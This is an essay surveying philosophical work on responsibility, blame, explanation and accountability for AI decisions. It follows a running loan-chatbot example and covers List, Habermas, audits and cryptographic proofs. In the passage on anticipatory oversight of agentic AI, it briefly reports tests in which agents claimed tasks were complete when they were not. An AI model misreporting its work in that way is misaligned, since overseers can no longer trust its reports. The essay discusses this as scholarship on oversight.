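List begins by arguing that some groups are agents. For him, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that set its goals, and the capacity to act on both. Economists cannot make sense of what a firm does without treating it as having beliefs and aims, and List takes this as a provisional reason to think that it really has them. People who happen to be walking down the same street do not form an agent, because treating them as one does not help explain what they do. He describes group agents as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics.

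List illustrates why this matters with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Holding the company responsible might have closed the gap between the harm and the responsibility assigned for it. List adds that wanting a culprit does not mean there is one, since nobody can hold a hurricane responsible for the houses it destroys.

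List therefore sets three conditions. The entity must be able to judge its own choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, it must have the information to make them, and it must have control over what it does. Consciousness is not one of them. List thinks it bears instead on whether an entity has rights for its own sake. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) takes a similarly practical view of freedom and asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent.

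Well-run companies can meet the first condition through ethics committees and compliance departments. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such companies *conversable*, meaning that others can challenge their actions with reasons and get reasons back. List sees nothing about electronic hardware that prevents an AI system from being conversable, though he did not claim in 2021 that any AI system truly was.

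One might object that a company is conversable only because its staff are. List answers that a company is conversable if it responds to reasons as a whole, however it does so, and that a machine would have to do so by other means. This defends the possibility of a conversable machine, but the example of companies cannot show that those other means exist, because companies rely on people, such as the employee who can read the applicant's letter of complaint to the lender and think about it.

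### Blaming a machine

List discusses fines and compensation but says little about blame. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 2024), Altehenger and Menges ask what blame does for people and whether blaming an AI system can do the same.

| What blame can do | When the target is an AI system |
|---|---|
| Give the guilty the harm they deserve | Probably fails, because blame does not hurt current systems; they doubt that this is valuable anyway |
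| Change the target's behaviour | Works if the system can recognise blame and learn from it |
| Start a conversation about the wrong | Not with current systems, though people can have the conversation among themselves |
| Register a protest | Works whether or not the target understands |
| Signal the blamer's values | Works, because bystanders and victims receive the signal |
| Adjust a relationship | Works, for instance when users stop relying on the system |

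Their main example is a self-driving car that puts a quick journey ahead of pedestrians' safety. A pedestrian who angrily blames the car stands up for her safety and shows others what she cares about, even if the car registers nothing. People condemn long-dead slaveholders for similar reasons.

Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have a *pro tanto* reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons may outweigh. They do not settle whether a machine can deserve blame. The usual objection to blaming the blameless is that it hurts them unfairly, but Altehenger and Menges think this objection does not apply to a machine that cannot be hurt. They concede that blaming the machine may let its designer or manufacturer off too lightly, and that sometimes we should blame only the designer or manufacturer.

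The argument is persuasive about blame but gives less support to the claim that machines can be held to standards of justification. The uses of blame that hold up best require nothing from the target, as when people blame a dead slaveholder. Starting a conversation is the use closest to asking for a justification, but Altehenger and Menges think current systems, including language models, cannot do their part in one because they cannot explain or justify how they reached their decisions. The loan applicant may have good reason to be angry with the chatbot, but her anger will not get her an answer.

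### What a machine has to lose

The hardest objection to the comparison with companies is that it is unclear how a chatbot could be penalized or bound by what it has said. A fine matters to a company because it has money. A court can question its officers, and the company that pays in June is the same one that did wrong in January. The lender's chatbot owns nothing and has no officers. It may run as a thousand copies at once, its engineers may retrain it overnight, and the lender can withdraw it the day before a hearing. If one copy tells the applicant on Monday that it will disregard the missed payment, it is hard to say what is bound by that promise on Tuesday.

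*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that unless the law makes an AI system a person, its developer will most likely hold the funds that compensate victims, which is ordinary corporate responsibility. It adds that when a system keeps learning after its sale, nobody controls it the way a board controls a company.

Defenders have several answers, and most of them lead back to people:

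- **Insurance.** List suggests backing AI responsibility with assets, guarantees or insurance. Somebody has to buy the policy, and if that is an owner who would otherwise be liable, the responsibility is the owner's. The reply to List prefers a no-fault scheme for medical AI, which would compensate injured patients without making anyone liable. Such a scheme gives responsibility to nobody. The patient gets the money, but the scheme does not itself require anyone to justify what happened.

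- **Legal personhood.** A 2017 European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good the damage they cause. Critics replied that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. List answers that making a company a legal person does not absolve its directors, so humans would remain responsible for their own part. But a machine's assets would have to come from someone, and if its owner supplied very little, a victim with a good claim might collect almost nothing.

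- **Registration.** List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only under a licence, which would depend on showing that the system or its legal representatives are fit to bear responsibility. He also cites a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, that would let investigators reconstruct a decision. A register could tell the applicant which version of the chatbot dealt with her and who was running it. The second fact would help her more, because it gives her someone to complain to.

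- **Persistent identity.** Copying is less of an obstacle than it looks. Companies replace their staff, merge and split, and the law decides who inherits their debts. A legislature could likewise treat every copy of one version as a single party and make later versions inherit its undertakings. Of all the answers, this one comes closest to leaving responsibility with the machine. It would work only if Monday's undertaking constrained what the later copies did and the engineers could not simply erase it. The operator would have to guarantee both, so the machine's standing would depend on a human promise.

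- **Liability of the operator.** Where a system cannot be made responsible, List would consider strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for the harm it does even if they were not at fault. This openly returns responsibility to people and companies. The reply to List calls it unfair, since the argument for a responsibility gap assumed that none of them was fully to blame.

A referee of List's paper suggested a version that is easier to defend. Employers are often liable for what their employees do in the course of their work, and courts judge negligence by an objective standard, whatever the person was thinking. A court could judge an AI system's conduct in the same way and make whoever deployed it pay if the conduct was unreasonable. The system would not need to feel remorse or be able to converse. In the loan case, a court could find that the chatbot refused the applicant on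 inadequate grounds and hold the lender liable.

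## The case that institutions owe the reasons and explanation helps them answer

A court can make the lender pay for a bad refusal without anyone telling the applicant why she was refused. Many philosophers think the lender and its staff, not the chatbot, owe her those reasons. On their view, the people and institutions that use a machine must justify the decisions made with it, however much of the work it does. Explanation helps them do this, because a lender that doesn't know why its model gave her a score of 50 will struggle to tell her whether the score was a good reason to refuse her.

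### From the responsibility gap to a person who decides

Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith make this case in the 2022 paper that gives their functional account of a machine's reasons. In their example, a company's software screens job applicants and ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and gender. Had Herbert, the personnel manager, rejected her on those grounds, she could have blamed him. But the company has automated the whole process, so no person rejected her. Philosophers have traditionally held people responsible only for what they controlled and knew they were doing, two conditions that go back to Aristotle. Perhaps nobody meets them here. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004.

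Baum, Mantel and colleagues give two reasons for wanting to close the gap. The first is that a manager who expects blame for a discriminatory decision will take more care over it. The second is that April has a claim of justice. A flood victim has nobody to be angry with, but people built and used the system that harmed April, and it seems wrong that none of them has to admit a fault and apologise. Baum and colleagues therefore want a person whom April can fittingly blame, which is more than answerability.

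It may be hard for her to blame the developers or whoever bought the software, because many people contributed to it and they may not have been able to foresee this result. It may even be the least biased system anyone could have built, in which case nobody did wrong by choosing it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues therefore want the software to recommend and a person, the "human in the loop", to decide. They allow exceptions where little is at stake or where nobody could react in time, as in some driverless cars.

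Putting Herbert back in charge is not enough to make him responsible for the discrimination, because he may still fail the knowledge condition. A woman who flips a switch and, through a freak chain of events, electrocutes her neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Herbert is in a similar position if he follows the advice of an accredited system. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. An explanation could help him find out. If he learns that the system gave weight to her university, hobbies and postcode, he may recognise a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and he can check how the system ranked similar candidates from elsewhere.

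They also argue from cases where the person and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, for good but not conclusive reasons, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have picked up a pattern he missed, perhaps that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation he cannot tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary whether or not he follows the system. And if he can use the system's advice only when it agrees with him, the company gains nothing by having both him and the system.

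The argument from disagreement goes too far, because a record showing that the system had been right in most of its disagreements with Herbert would give him good grounds for following it. Some philosophers think such a record makes explanation unnecessary, but Herbert still couldn't tell April what had counted against her.

### Why the explanation should give reasons

A list of factors would help Herbert less than one might expect. He and the system may differ about the facts, such as how much experience April has, or they may share the facts but differ about what those facts count for. Baum, Mantel and colleagues imagine that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and as evidence against April's integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but thinks April's rich and well-connected family would be good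 for business.

Suppose Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not paid the bribe. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what would have had to differ for the result to change. It doesn't tell him whether the bribe counted against April or only stopped her degree from counting in her favour. A *reason explanation* would state which considerations counted for and against her, how strongly, and which of them cancelled or weakened others. Herbert could then compare these considerations with his own, and if he changed his mind he could say why.

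To get such explanations out of a complex model, they suggest building a simpler one that gives nearly the same recommendations in similar cases, and reading the reasons off that. They accept that the result is an approximation, but reply that people's accounts of their own actions are approximations too. But if the simpler model leaves out a small effect of race, Herbert will miss what he most needed to know. The scheme also depends on how well human reviewers use the explanations.

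### The person who asks

Herbert needs the explanation before he decides, so that he knows what he is doing, and April needs it afterwards. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that discussions of responsibility have neglected people in April's position. He calls the person who acts the agent of responsibility and the person affected the *patient*, and holds that a responsible agent must be able to answer when the patient asks why. A banker who cannot say why the software advised refusing a customer has nothing to tell that customer. He also doesn't properly know what he is doing, since Aristotle counted ignorance of one's instrument as a kind of ignorance.

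An explainable machine is only a means to help the banker give his own answer. It has to be transparent enough for that, but he need not recount every step. When people explain things to one another, they select what the other person wants to know, so Coeckelbergh recommends asking those affected what kind of explanation they need. In some areas, such as high-frequency trading, decisions come so fast that any answer would arrive too late. He thinks society should consider whether to automate those decisions to that degree at all.

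Coeckelbergh assumes that only human beings can be responsible, so he gives List no reason to change his mind about machines. His main point would hold even if List were right, because a customer who could demand reasons from the software would still have a complaint against the bank that installed it.

### What citizens can demand

Political philosophers have long made a similar demand of anyone who has power over others. Rainer Forst holds that every person has a *right to justification*, so nobody may subject them to rules or actions without reasons they could accept as an equal. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on this idea to treat responsibility as a practice of justifying oneself to everyone whom one's actions affect, even indirectly. This responsibility also applies in advance, so people should act in ways they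 could justify whether or not anybody asks. She welcomes having a human in the loop, but argues that if nobody understands how a system reached its result, that human can explain what the institution hoped to achieve by using the system and still be unable to justify the result.

Binns, in *Algorithmic accountability and public reason*, argues that those who use algorithms owe justifications to the people they decide about. His standard is public reason, an idea political philosophers associate with John Rawls. It holds that in a society whose members disagree about religion and morality, those who exercise power should rely on principles that all reasonable people could accept. By this standard, the lender would have to defend both the factual assumption behind its model, that missed payments predict default, and the moral assumption that it is fair to judge people by missed payments.

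Vredenburgh (2021) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people need explanations to look after themselves inside large institutions. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, never learns the charge against him, so he can neither obey the rules nor contest the verdict. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*, which includes having a say in the rules, adjusting one's conduct to them and getting mistakes corrected. When people cannot avoid an institution that has power over their prospects, she argues, they have a right to the explanations that self-advocacy requires, as long as the burden of providing them is tolerable.

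These explanations are fairly modest. The institution must state its rules, the main reasons for them, and what people can generally do to satisfy them, but it doesn't have to trace how a model handled an individual case. It must also provide free expert help, because few people can use even a simple explanation on their own. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants got notices that said "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing.

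Releasing evidence of unfairness would not be an adequate substitute for giving the institution's reasons. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, a young man with bipolar disorder whom one employer after another rejected after he took personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw grounds for a discrimination complaint and filed one. Most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father, and without the reasons for using the test they would not know what to object to.

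Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community. In his view, power over people is normally permissible only if those who hold it follow proper procedures and have the right to hold it, and that right comes from the community's authorisation. People who cannot find out what they have authorised are like patients who consent to an operation without knowing which one. Lazar imagines a town that secretly appoints a thousand litter constables at random and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, she cannot prove her appointment, and Lazar doubts that her order gives the passer-by any reason to obey.

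Institutions that govern people by algorithm must therefore be able to show a reasonably competent citizen which rules the system applies and what data it learned from. They must also be able to show whether a trivial change in the inputs would have reversed a result, who made the choices behind the system, and who authorised them. They don't have to explain every decision as it happens, as long as they could if asked. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes up this argument and agrees that not every output has to be open to detailed examination, provided people have access to reasons or credible substitutes for them.

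Australia's "Robodebt" system, which looked for people who had earned too much for the benefits they received, illustrates the differences. It divided a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights. A casual worker might earn 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. The system would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight and could demand money she did not owe.

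| | What the lender owes over the loan | What the government owes over the debt notice |
|---|---|---|
| Forst | Reasons for the refusal that the applicant could accept as an equal | Reasons for averaging that people with irregular earnings could accept as equals |
| Binns | A defence of judging people by missed payments, on principles all reasonable people could accept | A defence of the same kind for treating irregular earnings as regular |
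| Vredenburgh | The limit of 30, what raises a score and why, what borrowers can do about it, and a free adviser | The averaging method, the case for it, and someone to help contest the notice |
| Lazar | Enough about the model's rules, data and makers for citizens to judge whether the lender uses its power properly | The same, with proof that somebody had the authority to adopt averaging |

Vredenburgh says that her explanations need not meet the standard of public justification. The lender has to give its rule and some grounds for thinking the rule appropriate, but the applicant may find those grounds weak. For Forst or Binns, the lender would then have failed the applicant. Vredenburgh's requirement is much easier to enforce, and an applicant who knows the grounds at least knows what to challenge.

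Vredenburgh and Lazar both discuss Robodebt and draw different lessons from it. Vredenburgh points out that once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, people could correct mistakes without learning how the system had handled their own files. Lazar stresses that the explanation exposed a rule the system should not have applied. A claimant who did owe the money can check the notice and find it correct, which leaves her little to contest. On Lazar's account, she may have no complaint of her own, but her fellow citizens still do, because the government used a power they had not given it.

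Lazar's theory fits the government better than the lender. Voters do not appoint lenders, and a woman whose bank transfer failed gains little from a report that lets the public assess the whole scoring system. But Lazar also says that proper procedure includes a chance to see the evidence against you and mount a defence, and this part of his theory would help her.

*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, and that public reason doesn't give them that right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems. Taylor's objection is a bigger problem for Baum, Mantel and colleagues than for Vredenburgh, because they need the reasons for a single recommendation, while she asks mostly for rules. But if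 the rules she asks for only approximate a complex model, an applicant might follow them and still be refused again. In response, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque systems that impose serious harms or decide on entitlements if people cannot learn how to comply. Where the stakes are lower, she would accept vaguer explanations.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks AI leaves too many people responsible, and he denies that there is a gap to close. By "responsible" he means answerable. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this *strict moral answerability* because she need not have been at fault or have foreseen the harm.

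Kiener's model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to call it bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. The parents may ask what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them a reply. Kiener explains this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to do what she had reason to do, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who could not take the children to the beach today ought to take them tomorrow. The driver can no longer keep the child safe, but answering to the parents is part of the next best thing.

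With AI, many people are in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when its sensors detect clear conditions, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for safety. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. The car crashes, though neither choice alone would have caused it to. Both were obliged to guard against crashes, so each is answerable for the whole crash, because sharing responsibility with others does not reduce one's own. The testers, regulators and interface designers may be answerable as well. Nobody could question them all, yet picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that somebody can solve the problem by volunteering to answer. Having agreed to this, she cannot complain that the others were not held to account. In the loan case the lender is the obvious volunteer.

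Strict answerability weakens one argument for explainable AI. Baum, Mantel and colleagues required Herbert to understand the recommendation so that someone could be blamed. If answerability is enough, ignorance doesn't excuse anyone from answering, and Kiener says that an answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed", with an assurance that the failure was beyond one's control. A driver may have nothing more to offer, but this would be a poor reply from a lender, because the applicant needs to know whether the missed payment is worth disputing. So the lender can owe her an answer without having an explanation, but it will often need one to give an answer she can use.

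### Answering for instructions given in advance

Keeping a human in the loop is also impractical when software acts continuously. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks by itself) that handles dozens of messages an hour for a woman who leads a research group. If she had to approve each reply, she would lose the time she hoped to save. But a series of sensible replies can add up to something she would never have approved. Over a week, the agent declines meetings that clash with earlier commitments, and a disproportionate number of them are with students asking for supervision.

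Baum, Kiener and colleagues propose that she answer for the instructions she gave the agent beforehand. These form a *normative agenda*, which sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must stop and ask her. Much of it comes from her role, since a supervisor has duties to students whether or not she has written them down. She then reviews what the agent has done, looks for patterns, and revises the agenda.

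A student who has gone without supervision can demand an answer from the supervisor. She did not know about each refusal, and on this account she did not need to. She must answer for whether the agenda protected what a supervisor ought to protect, and whether she checked the results often enough for the risks involved. She might justify the pattern by arguing that the other commitments were more urgent. Or she might offer an excuse, admitting that students should have had priority but pleading that she could not reasonably have anticipated the problem. If she can do neither, blame may follow. If she wrote a reasonable agenda and the agent did not follow it, the company that supplied the agent has to answer. Sometimes she and the company are both fully answerable for the same harm.

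This arrangement puts her reasons on record before anything goes wrong. The student is still owed an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed. But she needs records to compare with the agenda, and Baum, Kiener and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported tasks as complete when they were not. They say people should wait to deploy high-risk systems that cannot yet meet the requirements they set out. They also concede that writing agendas and filing inspection reports could become a ritual that gives only the appearance of control.

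Their account covers a single person supervising her own agents, and they say it would need further work before it applied to an institution. A lender or a welfare agency would first have to decide which of its staff writes the agenda, and whether an applicant can find out who that is.

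## The case that accountability does not depend on explanation

In Kiener's example, the lorry driver owes the child's parents an answer even if he cannot explain the accident. Several writers take a similar view of lenders and hospitals that use opaque models. They hold that people can call an institution to account for a model nobody can explain, and that even a perfect explanation would not by itself make the institution accountable.

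### A prediction of death and a queue for kidneys

Babic and colleagues, who argue for a right to justification, start from two medical cases. In one, a hospital uses a black-box model to estimate when patients will die. Stanford researchers built a similar model for palliative care, a neural network that uses health records to predict whether a patient will die within three to twelve months. Even if a doctor could explain to a woman exactly how the model reached her result, she might still object that she never wanted to know it, because the news could upend the time she has left. To justify telling her, the hospital would have to show that doing so respects her dignity and her right to run her own life, and how the model works has no bearing on that.

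In the other case, a black-box model decides who receives donated organs, and the resulting pattern of who gets them needs justifying. A patient called Tom asks why he is so low in the queue for a kidney. The hospital would have to compare him with the other patients on need, chance of a successful transplant and years of good health gained. It might also insist that race and religion must never count, whatever the consequences.

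Babic and colleagues then imagine that the queue has 100 places. Fifty white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, fill the first fifty places, and fifty Black patients in their twenties, all in good health, fill the rest. Tom is Black and comes 57th. This order is very hard to defend, and the reason is clear without examining the model. The hospital could argue that a random draw set the order, so the procedure at least was neutral. Babic and colleagues leave open whether a justification should address the procedure, the outcome or both, but they think a lottery would normally be the wrong way to allocate kidneys.

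They also describe a simple organ-allocation program that anyone can understand. It weighs all the accepted factors properly, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Understanding this program gives people a reason to distrust it, so explanation is not sufficient for trust. They argue that it is not necessary either, since people have relied on paracetamol for decades, with support from clinical trials and regulators, although scientists still do not fully know how it relieves pain. The comparison is slightly too favourable to the model, because someone who takes paracetamol can tell whether her headache has gone, while Tom cannot tell from his place in the queue whether the model ranked him correctly.

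Another example shows that some explanation is hard to avoid. During a flu outbreak, a hospital treats the sickest patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may be defensible if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. The hospital therefore has to explain the gap, though it can do so by examining the patients it turned away, without looking inside the model.

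### Accountability as a social practice

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) thinks the debate pays too much attention to opaque algorithms and too little to the people around them. She adopts Bovens's actor and forum but treats accountability as a social practice based on shared expectations about who owes an account of what. The purpose of accountability is to limit power.

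These expectations are not always settled. A president may deny owing anybody an explanation, but it would be odd to conclude that this makes him unaccountable. Johnson argues that repeated public demands help create the obligation to explain. A company that responds to complaints about pollution with a report on its charitable giving dodges the question, but it also reinforces the idea that the public is entitled to ask.

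Johnson's main example is a bridge that collapses because a beam failed. Investigators ask whether the manufacturer made a flawed beam, whether the engineers specified the wrong size, whether the builders installed it badly, and whether somebody allowed too much weight on the bridge. Standards already exist for each of these people's work. Johnson found few comparable standards for algorithms. Designers had no publicly agreed rules for selecting data or deciding when a model was accurate enough, and organisations used algorithms as they saw fit. Without such standards, a lender could publish every detail of its scoring model and a regulator still could not judge whether the lender had tested it properly.

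In her view, the algorithm cannot be the actor because it cannot have obligations, answer questions or face consequences. List would dispute this as a claim about all possible machines, but it fairly describes the scoring model.

The bridge also gives some support to the view that accountability depends on explanation. Investigators had to discover that the beam failed before they knew whose work to examine. If nobody can trace a bad refusal to the payment data, the model's training or the limit of 30, the applicant can still hold the lender to account as an organisation, but the lender or a court will find it much harder to identify the supplier or analyst who made the mistake.

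Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, argue that transparency and explanation depend on accountability, rather than the reverse. In their view, a duty to be transparent or to explain has no practical effect unless somebody can be held accountable for breaching it.

Explanations may even hinder accountability. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) worry that people will blame a system that seems to give reasons, and so pay less attention to its developers. An applicant who is told that a higher income would have got her the loan may also seem to have had control over the result, and so to be partly to blame for it. The worry is plausible but remains a conjecture. The studies they cite found that people blame algorithms for harm whether or not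 the algorithms explain their decisions, and that in bail decisions they blame them about as much as human judges.

### When people disagree about the standard

Johnson wants new norms, but people may not agree on them. Lechterman describes a credit-scoring system that achieves its designers' aims of extending loans to more people and reducing defaults, but treats some applicants unfairly. People who judge the system by intentions or results will approve of it, but those who look at how it treats each applicant may not. Making the lender more accountable cannot settle that disagreement, because the two sides want to hold it to different standards.

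Lechterman also does not expect public reason, the standard Binns proposed, to help much, since most disputes in AI ethics are already between positions that reasonable people could accept. Rival codes of ethics can make matters worse by letting companies choose whichever burdens them least. Accountability to the wrong people is not a virtue either, since officials who faithfully carry out the orders of a genocidal regime are highly accountable to it.

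Accountability can still be useful while people disagree about what counts as fair lending. They mostly agree about basic human rights, so a forum can expose and punish gross violations without waiting for a full theory of fairness. Records and impact assessments also show people what a lender is doing, which they need to know before they can argue about what it should do. However, Lechterman suggests that where a precise explanation is essential to justifying a decision, as in criminal sentencing, restricting the use of AI may be wiser than demanding explanations it cannot supply.

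### Testing outcomes across groups

A regulator can learn a lot about the lender's model by comparing its results for different groups. Suppose that, among applicants who would have repaid, the lender refuses one in ten white people and three in ten Black people. Nobody needs to understand how the model works to see that the lender should answer for this difference.

Statistics of this kind can have legal force. In most American discrimination cases, according to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), the person complaining must produce some evidence of intentional bias before the other side has to explain itself. In certain areas, including jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or sex can be enough to trigger that requirement. The statistical test then leads back to explanation,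 because it determines when the decision-maker must give one.

If the lender passes, the regulator knows that the model does not produce this kind of gap between the groups compared, but not whether 30 is a sensible limit or whether the model mistreats a group left out of the comparison. The figures are also partly guesswork, because a lender rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. *FairZK* (2025) notes that a model can be fair on the data used to test it and unfair on other data.

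### Proving that the lender kept to its rule

The applicant may instead suspect that the lender changed its rule when it saw her name. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, use the term *procedural regularity* for decisions made under an announced set of rules that the decision-maker applies consistently. Publishing the program would not prove that the lender had followed its rules, because the applicant could not tell whether it had used that program on her. An official could also rerun a program that involves chance, such as a visa lottery, until his favourites won.

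Their solution relies on cryptography. In the loan case it would go as follows:

1. Before it receives any applications, the lender computes a *commitment* to its model and its limit, and publishes it. A commitment is a short piece of data that works like a sealed envelope. It reveals nothing about the contents, but the lender cannot swap them later without being caught.
2. For each applicant, the lender makes similar commitments to the data it used and the decision it reached.
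3. It publishes a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that the sealed model, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed decision. The proof discloses none of the three.
4. If the applicant sues, a court can order the lender to open the envelopes and check that they match what it published.

A proof can also show that the rule has a particular property, for instance that a woman's score would have been the same if she were a man. With *FairZK*, a company can prove that its secret model meets a measure of fairness between groups, and each customer can check that the company used that model to decide her case. Banks that want to prove compliance without revealing data mostly use secure hardware instead, according to *ZK-SR117* (2026), so the examiner has to trust the manufacturer.

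This would show the applicant that the lender applied the same rule to her as to everyone else. As Kroll and colleagues point out, it would not show that the rule is any good. Nor would it show that the data were accurate. If a clerk had typed the wrong date for a payment, the proof would confirm that the lender had correctly applied its rule to a false record.

### Bringing in an outside auditor

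An auditor can test a decision-maker without seeing its reasoning. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of car dealers in which women and minorities got worse prices than white men even when they used the same negotiating strategy. An auditor could similarly send the lender pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's street. If the scores differed, the street must affect them, directly or through something the lender associates with it.

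But testing from the outside is the weakest way to examine software. Another study that Kroll and colleagues discuss found that changing a user's gender altered the job advertisements shown, but the researchers could not identify the mechanism or say whether the result would hold beyond their data. Auditors do better with more access, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists documentation, traceable data and logs among the things they need. They don't need a full explanation of the model, but the lender must give them access to its records.

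It is difficult to give auditors both independence and access. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that external auditors gain independence but lose access, and that the EU's AI Act leaves most categories of high-risk system to internal assessment. New York City created the first regulated market for external AI audits with Local Law 144, which covers hiring software and took effect in July 2023. The survey calls the early evidence cautionary and notes that researchers had predicted problems if lawmakers required audits without standardising them.

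A good audit could establish whether the lender tests its model, keeps proper records and uses the model as it claims. But the auditor might check only a few hundred files out of many thousands, and the applicant might never learn whether hers was among them.

### Making the lender pay without proof of fault

Strict liability also works without examining how the model reached its decision, because, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain, the defendant's reasons are irrelevant. List would consider it where a machine cannot be made responsible. American product law uses strict liability so that manufacturers, who have the expertise, bear the burden of testing what they sell. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) illustrates strict liability with the example of someone who unnecessarily stores explosives near pedestrians.

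If a lender had to compensate everyone it refused because of a false record, it would have a strong motive to check its records, and no court would need to understand its model. But refusing a loan is not in itself an injury, so legislators would first have to define which refusals qualify for compensation. An applicant would then have to show that the error caused her refusal. Strict liability also leaves out much of what Bovens meant by accountability, because the lender faces consequences without having to justify anything, and a rich lender may prefer to pay the compensation.

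### The applicant whom the tests miss

Suppose the lender passes every check by refusing similar proportions of each group, proving that it used its announced model and getting a clean report from its auditor. The applicant missed her payment only because a bank transfer failed, and the model cannot distinguish that from unwillingness to pay. She is one person among ten thousand, so her case hardly affects the statistics. If it is wrong to refuse someone for her bank's mistake, she has been wronged, and nothing in the published results would help her find out how. Lechterman concedes that someone in her position may have little basis for judging whether the process treated her properly. Kroll and colleagues likewise say that making a rule transparent is no substitute for reviewing individual decisions.

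Defenders can reply that she needs a review of her case, which does not require an explanation of the model. Babic and colleagues suggest a system like a court of appeal, in which people can apply for a justification but do not receive one automatically. They would require justifications for sensitive decisions about scarce resources, such as medical care, but not for each trade in a high-frequency market. They argue that having to justify a decision is a check on power because it forces the decision-maker to say something that others can dispute.

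In the loan case, an employee could read the applicant's file, confirm with her bank that the transfer failed, remove the missed payment and run the model again. If her score fell from 50 to 25, the lender should reconsider. If it stayed above 30, the lender would have to defend refusing her on her income alone. Running the model again yields a small counterfactual explanation, so the reply still relies on some explanation, but nobody has to inspect the model's internal workings.

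The reply works here because the file is short and the applicant knows what is wrong with it. Suppose the model used thousands of entries, from the shops she visits to the time of day she filled in the form. Neither she nor the reviewer could check them all, and changing them one at a time would miss any that mattered only in combination. To know which entries had raised her score, they would need an explanation of how the model had handled her case.

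Review is harder when every entry in an applicant's file is true but the model is wrong about what the entries mean for someone like her, because the reviewer has nothing to correct. He can point to the model's good record, but that record is about other borrowers. Alternatively, he can assess her application himself and give her his own reasons, but then her justification comes from a person making the decision again without the model. A lender can afford to do that for the few who appeal, but an applicant who doesn't know the model misjudged her has little reason to appeal.

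## What fair dialogue demands of a participant

Suppose the applicant does appeal, and the lender lets her argue her case with its chatbot. She writes that her bank failed to make the transfer. The chatbot politely gives its grounds and adds that it understands her perspective. She accepts the refusal. Whether she got a fair hearing depends on how she came to accept it. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, spent much of his career working out what people take for granted when they try to settle something by argument. His account is the usual starting point for judging exchanges like this.

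### What a speaker claims

Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant, "You missed a payment in March, so we can't lend to you." According to Habermas, he is claiming at once that what he says is true, that it is right for him to treat her this way, and that he means it. She can reject what he says by challenging any one of these claims. She can show that the money arrived, argue that nobody should lose a loan through a bank's mistake, or accuse him of hiding his real reason.

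By speaking, the officer also guarantees that he could support these claims if she asked, which Habermas calls *redeeming* them. A speaker who asserts something accepts an obligation to defend it "against all future objections", as Habermas wrote in *Communicative Ethics* (1998), while knowing that it may turn out to be false. This resembles Brandom's idea of commitment, but it also covers rightness and sincerity.

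Critics have disputed whether there are exactly three such claims. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports, one objected that people also reject remarks for their volume or style. Another, Joseph Heath, argued that only the claim to truth is part of what a sentence means, since people can understand a demand without knowing how anyone would justify it. The applicant needs only the weaker point that these are three fair ways to challenge what the officer said.

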